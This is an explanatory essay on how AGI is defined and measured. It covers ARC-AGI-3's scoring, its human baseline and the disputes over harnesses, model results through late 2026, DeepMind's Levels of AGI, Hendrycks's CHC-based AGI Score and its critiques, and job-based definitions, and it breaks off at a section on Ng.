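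One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player can find out which shape to steer, where it should go and how the guards behave only by moving and watching. The paper divides this into four abilities: exploring, modeling how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

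The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They accepted a level only if random play solved it at most once in 10,000 tries, so that luck would not be enough. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should be of limited help. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

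### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on a level with a human baseline for the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize squared the ratio because it thought half credit for double the actions was too generous, and because it wanted to penalize trial and error. The top two entries in a 2025 preview contest had both tried large numbers of moves in a partly informed way, and the winner scored 12.58%.

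ARC Prize set the 115% limit so that one lucky shortcut could not make up for much weakness elsewhere. The paper's formula applies the limit to the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum for a level. To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human. The model in the example, which needed 100 actions to the human's 10, would therefore be stopped at 50 and get nothing for the level.

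Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 points for the first three levels and a quarter of 4 points for the fourth. That makes 7 out of a possible 21, or 33%, even though it finished two-thirds of the levels. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall result is the average across games.

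Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points, although ARC Prize reports the cost of a run separately. In terms of Chollet's formula, the action count measures experience within the game, but the score doesn't account for priors. The foundation relies on the novelty of the games to stop extra knowledge from helping, so a high score is evidence of efficient learning only to the extent that the games are new to the model.

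### The human study and the argument over its baseline

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's post on the human data reports 458 participants. The organizers didn't select for skill at puzzles or tell players that the games were for testing AI. Each person had one attempt at each game, with a 30-minute limit, and half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of about ten people completed every level.

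At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave a misleading picture of the typical player by summarizing the gap as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

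momom2, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a metric that would produce the result they wanted. The baseline for a level ignores everyone who failed it, and the squared ratio then punishes any AI that falls short. momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the answer, later put the average tester at 48% on the public games.

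ARC Prize's central claim is that people can solve every game without training, which can be true even if the average person can't solve all of them. The switch to the median finisher in April and the rise in the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115% together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

The critics are right about the headline. On the public games, a model that scored 48% would have matched the average tester, but readers of the launch post would have thought it less than halfway to human level. The same flaw makes later results more impressive, because a model that reaches 100% has met a standard that many of the human players did not. momom2 also objected that the squared ratio makes the score almost binary, so it mainly shows whether a system matches the best people. The results since July don't support this, as several models' scores have been spread widely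 between 0% and 100%.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table follows the leading results. All of them are for the semi-private games except OpenAI's July run, which used the public ones.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
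| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own, public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider adapter |

The July run on the public games started the argument about harnesses. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), company researchers say they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not simple puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning, so after every move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history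 exceeded 175,000 characters.

Keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing older material instead of dropping it raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text the model produced to about a sixth. The comparison starts from 13.3% rather than the better-known 7.8% because the 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness and in the provider adapter, which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, and the best standard run cost $26,098. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes.

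With the adapter, Astra beat the median human finisher on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. The foundation now thinks that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. Some of Astra's notes resembled algebra, with compact formulas for the positions of objects and the planned order of moves.

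The 99.9% run was less efficient than people in terms of money. It cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, roughly 27 times what ARC Prize paid a person per game attempted, before bonuses.

The later scores are harder to interpret because ARC Prize's results page gives one figure per model and does not name the harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with a provider adapter. The page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is also far above Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness. Google's and Anthropic's scores probably come from adapters as well, but ARC Prize doesn't confirm this, so comparing them with Astra's 62.7% would be a mistake.

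ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-3 and a DeepSeek model about 6%. Missing harness labels make small differences unreliable, but Inkling's drop from 81.7% to 2.55% suggests that skill at the grid puzzles transfers poorly to the games, and it supports the foundation's decision to change the format.

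### Which harness is the fair test

ARC Prize originally argued for a minimal harness because a general system shouldn't need help with a new task. A harness that people have written for these games contains some of their intelligence, so the score measures them as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6's hand-crafted harness failed on an unfamiliar game, which is good evidence for this. Testing every company's models with the same minimal harness also makes comparisons fairer.

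TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* applies this reasoning to Astra. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW concludes that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model.

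OpenAI argues that every score depends on a harness, and that testers should choose the one people use in practice. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. TNW acknowledges that any developer can switch on the adapter's features, which weakens TNW's distinction between the system OpenAI tested and the one it sells. The standard harness also may not have been neutral. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models, without features that Anthropic's interface offered.

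The adapter is the better basis for comparing AI with people. Human players remembered their plans and hunches from one move to the next, without having to start again from brief notes. The adapter gives a model similar continuity without giving it any information about the games. For comparing different companies' models, the standard harness has the advantage of identical conditions. It also lets ARC Prize read the notes, whereas the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden from the foundation. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is sensible because they are useful for different comparisons.

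The line between general memory and help with the task is less clear than either side implies. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general-purpose agent with one organized specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialized agent did better, although it had no extra rules or solutions, only procedures for using the information it already had. In one experiment, using a simple script instead of the general agent to determine when to restart a failed level closed 34% to 60% of the gap. In another, adding one instruction to stop and report difficulties raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Some of the gain may have come from extra computation, since the better-performing agents also cost more to run.

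ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For the maze game, Astra built a navigation program, then separate programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. This setup is further from the conditions of the human players, who had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

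Vision raises a similar problem, because people see the games as pictures while the models receive each frame as text containing 4,096 cell values. The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* includes the claim that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. If so, low scores might not be good evidence about learning. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues the opposite, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it was given a good hand-made strategy in the same format. The format therefore didn't prevent success on that game, but some of the gain may have come from the strategy helping the model to read the grid.

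### Why ARC Prize does not treat 100% as proof of AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize agrees that Astra passed its test, but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched the test that saturation would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are a small and tidy part of what people can learn. Unlike much of ordinary life, they have fixed rules, actions that always have the same effect, and levels with a definite end.

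Another difficulty is that the games may not be new to the model. A lab could train a model on similar puzzles, and the Witness results hint that this happened with Claude Opus 5. The model's skill would then come from its training data rather than from efficient learning, as Chollet warned, and the action count wouldn't reveal this. Private games make such training harder, but only the labs know what they trained on.

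ARC Prize has been more willing to draw conclusions from low scores than from high ones. When it published the human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This asymmetry has a logical basis. If AGI means being able to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, one clear failure shows that a system isn't AGI, but success on 135 games, or on many more, still leaves other skills untested.

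The drawback of this logic is that passing the test can never confirm that a model meets the definition, because ARC Prize replaces the test whenever a model passes it. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". Anyone who suspects that the foundation will always find another reason to withhold the label can cite the release of three benchmarks in seven years as evidence.

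In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI, a criterion he and his colleagues quote in their 2026 report. This stopping point answers part of the objection by describing what success would look like, but it includes no test for whether creating such tasks is impossible. Hundreds of designers failing to find one over several years would be much stronger evidence than a few failing for a month. ARC Prize could make the criterion usable by announcing in advance how many people will search, for how long, and what would count as easy for a regular person.

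ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so such tests would move away from the comparison with ordinary learners that has defined the series since 2019. If ARC Prize turned to them because it could no longer find simple tasks that AI fails, that would be evidence, by Chollet's criterion, that AGI had arrived.

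## Matching people across the range of mental abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns one kind of game. A system could get a perfect score and still be unable to follow a film or recall last week's conversation. Another group of definitions therefore compares AI with people across the whole range of mental abilities. Researchers have to choose which abilities to test, which people to compare the AI with and how to combine the results.

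### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Levels of AGI scale, which rates a system on two axes. *Performance* is how well the system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A chess computer can therefore rate very highly on performance without counting as general. The table gives the scale's thresholds and some of the paper's examples from 2023.

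| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (first called "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
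| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill. For essay writing in English, for example, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is a "Competent AGI" if it reaches the median of such people on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some of them. This is a higher bar than the median human level, because most adults lack skills such as programming, but Genewein and colleagues equate the two. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall.

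Morris and colleagues don't say how to measure any of this. They also don't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are required. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. A model that reaches the median on 70% of tasks would therefore probably not meet their standard, even though 70% is "most" in the ordinary sense.

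One proposal is a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system should be able to do. Its proponents would accept a system as general for practical purposes if it passed nearly all of the tasks, including the new ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of breadth would record partial generality better than a choice between "narrow" and "general", but testers would still need to agree on the tasks.

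The scale rates what a system can do in a demonstration, whether or not anyone has put it to use. A legal ban on using a system, for example, doesn't lower its rating. However, the rating can overstate how well a system performs in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users found it hard to write prompts that brought out its best work.

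### Minimal AGI and the search for failures

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the scale, also uses a simpler threshold. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. With a lower threshold, AGI could still fail at things that people expect of one another. Many people would fail to meet a much higher one, although Legg takes it for granted that people have general intelligence. He uses "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

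The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* defends a low threshold on the grounds that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a definition that the average person fails is flawed. This argument counts against reserving the term AGI for the higher DeepMind levels. Most people would not meet even the Competent AGI level, because it requires at least median performance on many skills they lack.

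Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a threshold closer to full AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he uses the term AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he has proposed testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity.

Legg's own test has two stages. Testers first give the system a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or more to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and may look inside the system to find one. If the team has found nothing after a few months, Legg would accept for most practical purposes that the system is AGI.

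This resembles Chollet's criterion, under which AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. Legg's version is more usable because it specifies roughly who searches for such tasks and for how long, but the result still depends on what "typically" means. If it means the median score on each task, almost nobody would pass, since an ordinary person falls below the median on about half of any long list of tasks. If it means things that nearly every adult can do, most people would pass.

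Legg's examples fit the second reading. Legg said that models in December 2025 had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was farther away, and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He also said they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job.

Legg has also defined AGI as better than typical human performance on "virtually all" cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the definition he and Legg had discussed in public the year before. The "virtually all" definition requires a system to beat typical people, not just match them as in the podcast version. But it allows exceptions, while the two-stage test allows none.

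These differences affect the forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that in November 2026 his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 was 65%.

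Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His forecast is bolder than Legg's because it covers the full range of human cognition, which Legg's 2025 estimate placed in the early 2030s.

### How psychologists derived a list of human abilities

The podcast and the DeepMind scale leave open how to choose the tasks for Legg's suite. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues take theirs from the study of human intelligence. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To specify what that adult can do, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

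CHC rests on *factor analysis*, a statistical method researchers use to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain people's scores on many tests. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation (recognizing a shape after it has turned) and paper folding (picturing how a creased sheet will look). A researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other at all.

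| | Vocabulary | Knowledge | Rotation | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Rotation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Folding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

The tests fall into two pairs. One explanation is that vocabulary and knowledge both depend on a verbal ability, while rotation and folding both depend on a visual one. Psychologists call such an ability a *factor*, and a test's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is all that two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 explain the correlations within each pair, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

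A correlation of 0.5 between the two factors would explain the correlations of 0.32 between verbal and visual tests, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. People with strong verbal ability therefore tend to have strong visual ability too. A more general factor, which psychologists call *g*, could account for this. If both abilities have the same loading on *g*, that loading is about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

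Real studies use far more tests, but CHC theory has a similar structure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they also refer readers to its critics.

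### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues turn the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each. The total is the *AGI Score*, and a score of 100% means AGI. They compare GPT-4 (2023) with GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
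| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about colored pens | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a story from the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
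| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that doesn't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is scored in parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for finding rules from examples, and nothing for adaptation. The adaptation task, worth 1%, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which a person sorts cards by color, shape or number and must infer the current rule from being told "right" or "wrong". ARC-AGI-3 requires similar inference from feedback, so GPT-6 Astra would probably earn that point today.

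The zero for memory storage has more serious consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a system retains new associations, stories and exact sequences, and GPT-5 scored zero on all three. They compare this to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each new session.

Developers work around the problem by putting large amounts of text into the model's *context window*, the material it can use at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Another example is letting a model search for facts it can't reliably recall.

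The label "contortion" doesn't fit well with a functional definition. If a system remembers what a person would remember, it shouldn't matter whether it uses a context window, a notebook or changes to its network. But Hendrycks and colleagues also give a functional reason for their judgment: long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. This can be tested, and if a system with a notebook could recall a conversation from three weeks earlier and apply a correction it received then, it should get the marks.

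The AGI Score is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed dataset. Anyone can judge whether a system has mastered the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it hard for a developer to train for particular questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing questions to catch systems that have memorized the answers. However, two graders may give the same system different scores. The researchers accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

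In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is a 2025 model's score, so it can't show how close the models of late 2026 are. There is some evidence that the memory problem outlasted GPT-5. According to Tom's Guide, in April 2026 Hassabis named continual learning, memory and inconsistent reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve.

### What an average hides

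A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage would have an AGI Score of 90%, which looks close to human level, but it couldn't retain anything it learned. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with it. Their formal definition avoids the problem because only 100% counts as AGI, so no strength can make up for a missing point. The total can still mislead readers who treat a score of 57% or 90% as the share of progress already made toward AGI.

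Fourati proposes a different calculation. The usual average belongs to a family called *generalized means*, which differ in how far a high score can offset a low one. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down still more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. The next table shows the effect for a system with perfect scores in nine domains and a weak score in one.

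| Score in the tenth domain | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati's proposed score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, so it combines lenient and strict ways of counting. With this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58%, the total Fourati used, to 24%.

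Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's lower figure of 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to equate a percentage of puzzles solved with a percentage of human ability. GPT-6.2 later scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that its abilities are 95.8% balanced.

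The treatment of zeros is a more technical weakness. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, which matches a calculation that counts its zero for memory storage as one-millionth of a full score. Counting that zero as 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39%, even though GPT-5's memory would be no better.

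Fourati also calculated the effect of raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. This fits the idea that memory is a bottleneck, and it would give a developer who wanted a higher score a strong reason to work on memory. But part of the increase comes from the small positive number used in place of the original zero when calculating the geometric mean.

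A deeper problem with scoring by the weakest ability is that not every ability is essential. A deaf mathematician would get zero for most of auditory processing, so a general intelligence score based on the geometric mean would be close to zero. With the average, the mathematician would lose at most 10 points. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that a machine may not need every sense to behave intelligently either.

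The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. When Fourati applied geometric means inside the domains, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19% because it scored zero on card sorting. If researchers kept splitting abilities into smaller ones, everyone would eventually score zero on at least one.

It would be better to decide first which abilities are essential and then set a minimum for each. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) partly does this. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, learning and memory, takes a system's worst result within each family, and requires the system to meet a separate threshold in every family. The debate is then about which families and thresholds to choose, as it should be, because that choice depends on what "general" means and no formula can settle it.

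### DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid a total score altogether. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* they propose testing ten faculties and comparing the system with people on each. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
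- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list comes from research in psychology and neuroscience and partly overlaps with the AGI Score's domains. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are separate entries in it, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains. Mathematics is a domain in the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues treat it as one use of broader faculties.

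They propose that each task isolate one faculty as far as possible, and that each faculty have several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. Test sets should be kept private so that they don't end up in training data, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results.

People then take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least secondary school. This standard is lower than the AGI Score's well-educated adult, and researchers can measure it. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The criticism of the AGI Score is fair, because its 100% describes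 an ideal adult and is not based on any sample of real people.

The result is a *cognitive profile*, which shows the percentage of the human sample that the system beats on each faculty. A hypothetical system might beat 95% of people at reasoning, 80% at perception and 20% at learning. According to the paper, such a system would be likely to struggle in at least some real situations, whatever its average. A system above the median on all ten faculties would be likely to do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though the paper still calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

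Even the middle standard is higher than it sounds. Suppose people's scores on the ten faculties follow the normal bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, as the verbal and visual abilities do in the invented example above. Only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people on any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means "scores below the median", ten out of 11 people couldn't match it either. A low minimum on every faculty, such as the 10th percentile, would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a generally intelligent person.

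Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users always get the model with its tools. They recognize that this can spoil a test, since a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they require that people get the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well people and the system search.

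The paper contains no results, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. It reports that good tests exist for parts of problem solving, perception and knowledge, but there are large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Its authors were working with academic researchers to fill these gaps. Learning is the most important one, since both Legg and Hassabis name it as a weakness of current systems.

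### Whether human abilities are the right list for machines

CHC describes how people differ from one another, not how a mind works. Its factors come from correlations between test scores, so factor analysis would miss an ability that every adult had equally. Adults differ little in recognizing a chair or knowing that a dropped glass may break. A machine might fail at such things, so a list drawn only from differences between people could omit abilities that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by adding tests of common sense and of judging whether a video clip is physically plausible.

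The correlations may not carry over to machines either. People who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, and a limited working memory holds back reasoning. But GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. A psychologist can estimate a person's ability from a few tests because the untested skills usually go with the tested ones, but nobody can assume this about a machine.

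Hendrycks and colleagues mention studies that found AI systems' capabilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used in training. Models with more training tend to be better at many things at once, so comparing many models may well produce something like *g*. This would show that training improves many skills together, but not that the skills depend on one another as they seem to in people.

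Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether human intelligence tests suit machines before using them, because many may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. Burnell and colleagues go further and concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI. They therefore consider only how well a system keeps track of information over time, without separating long-term from short-term memory, which they regard as mechanisms of the human brain. The AGI Score, by contrast, gives working memory, long-term storage and retrieval a domain each. Memory therefore makes up 30% of the score, and a machine that stored everything in one place would still have to take three tests designed around how people remember.

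A good reply to this objection is that a definition of human-level ability needs a list of what people can do, and the list is useful whether or not machines organize their abilities in the same way. A driving test covers parking and overtaking because drivers need both, even if no part of a self-driving car corresponds to "parking ability". This justifies using CHC as a checklist, but not the equal weights or the assumption that a few questions can stand for a whole domain. Hendrycks and colleagues accept both limits. They call their weights one of many reasonable choices, and say that solving the example questions is necessary but usually not enough to show that a system has mastered a task.

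Some of the test items are also open to objection. The knowledge questions ask for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which many well-educated adults couldn't answer. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, rather than anyone with a college degree. This makes the score consistent, but the "well-educated adult" of the definition may then be rare. The researchers also concede that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures.

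GPT-5 earned only 3 of the 10 points on the speed tests, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its slow handling of images and sound. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. Moving the same model to faster chips could raise its AGI Score even though it had learned nothing. Speed may still be worth measuring, because a faster system is more capable for someone who needs a quick answer. But counting it as a tenth of general intelligence gives it as much weight as all of mathematics or all of on-the-spot reasoning.

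Reading is a different task for a language model than for a person. People see or touch letters, while a model receives text already divided into chunks, which makes long documents easy for it and spelling surprisingly hard. GPT-4 got no points on a test of letters and words that included finding the missing letter in "do_r". Burnell and colleagues suggest judging such a system by the result, so an AGI would have to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

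## Doing most of the work that people are paid for

Anyone who defines AGI by mental abilities has to decide which abilities to include. Definitions based on work instead use the jobs that people do for pay as a ready-made list of things worth doing.

Paid work is varied. A translator, a wedding planner and a tax accountant need different knowledge and deal with people in different ways. The ability to do most jobs also matters outside AI research, because a machine that had it would change how people earn a living, whatever it scored on puzzles. And the work is judged by clients who don't care whether AI looks clever. For example, a client will reject a floor plan in which a door opens onto a wall.

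### Nilsson's employment test

In the 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Nilsson argued that researchers should build general, educable systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each job. The fraction of jobs automated doesn't show which approach was used, because a thousand special-purpose programs that each do one job could produce the same fraction as one system that had learned them all. A tester who wants evidence of general ability therefore has to check how each job was automated as well as how many were.

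### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". A program that only matched professional translators would pass Nilsson's test for that job but not the Charter's. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to direct each step, even if it doubles that person's output.

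"Most" is harder to interpret, because the Charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by pay or by headcount. Suppose that in an economy of 100 workers, 45 work at computers for $80,000 a year and 55 do physical work for $40,000. A system that outperforms people at all the computer work and none of the physical work does 62% of the work measured by pay, but only 45% measured by headcount.

### Ng's remote job

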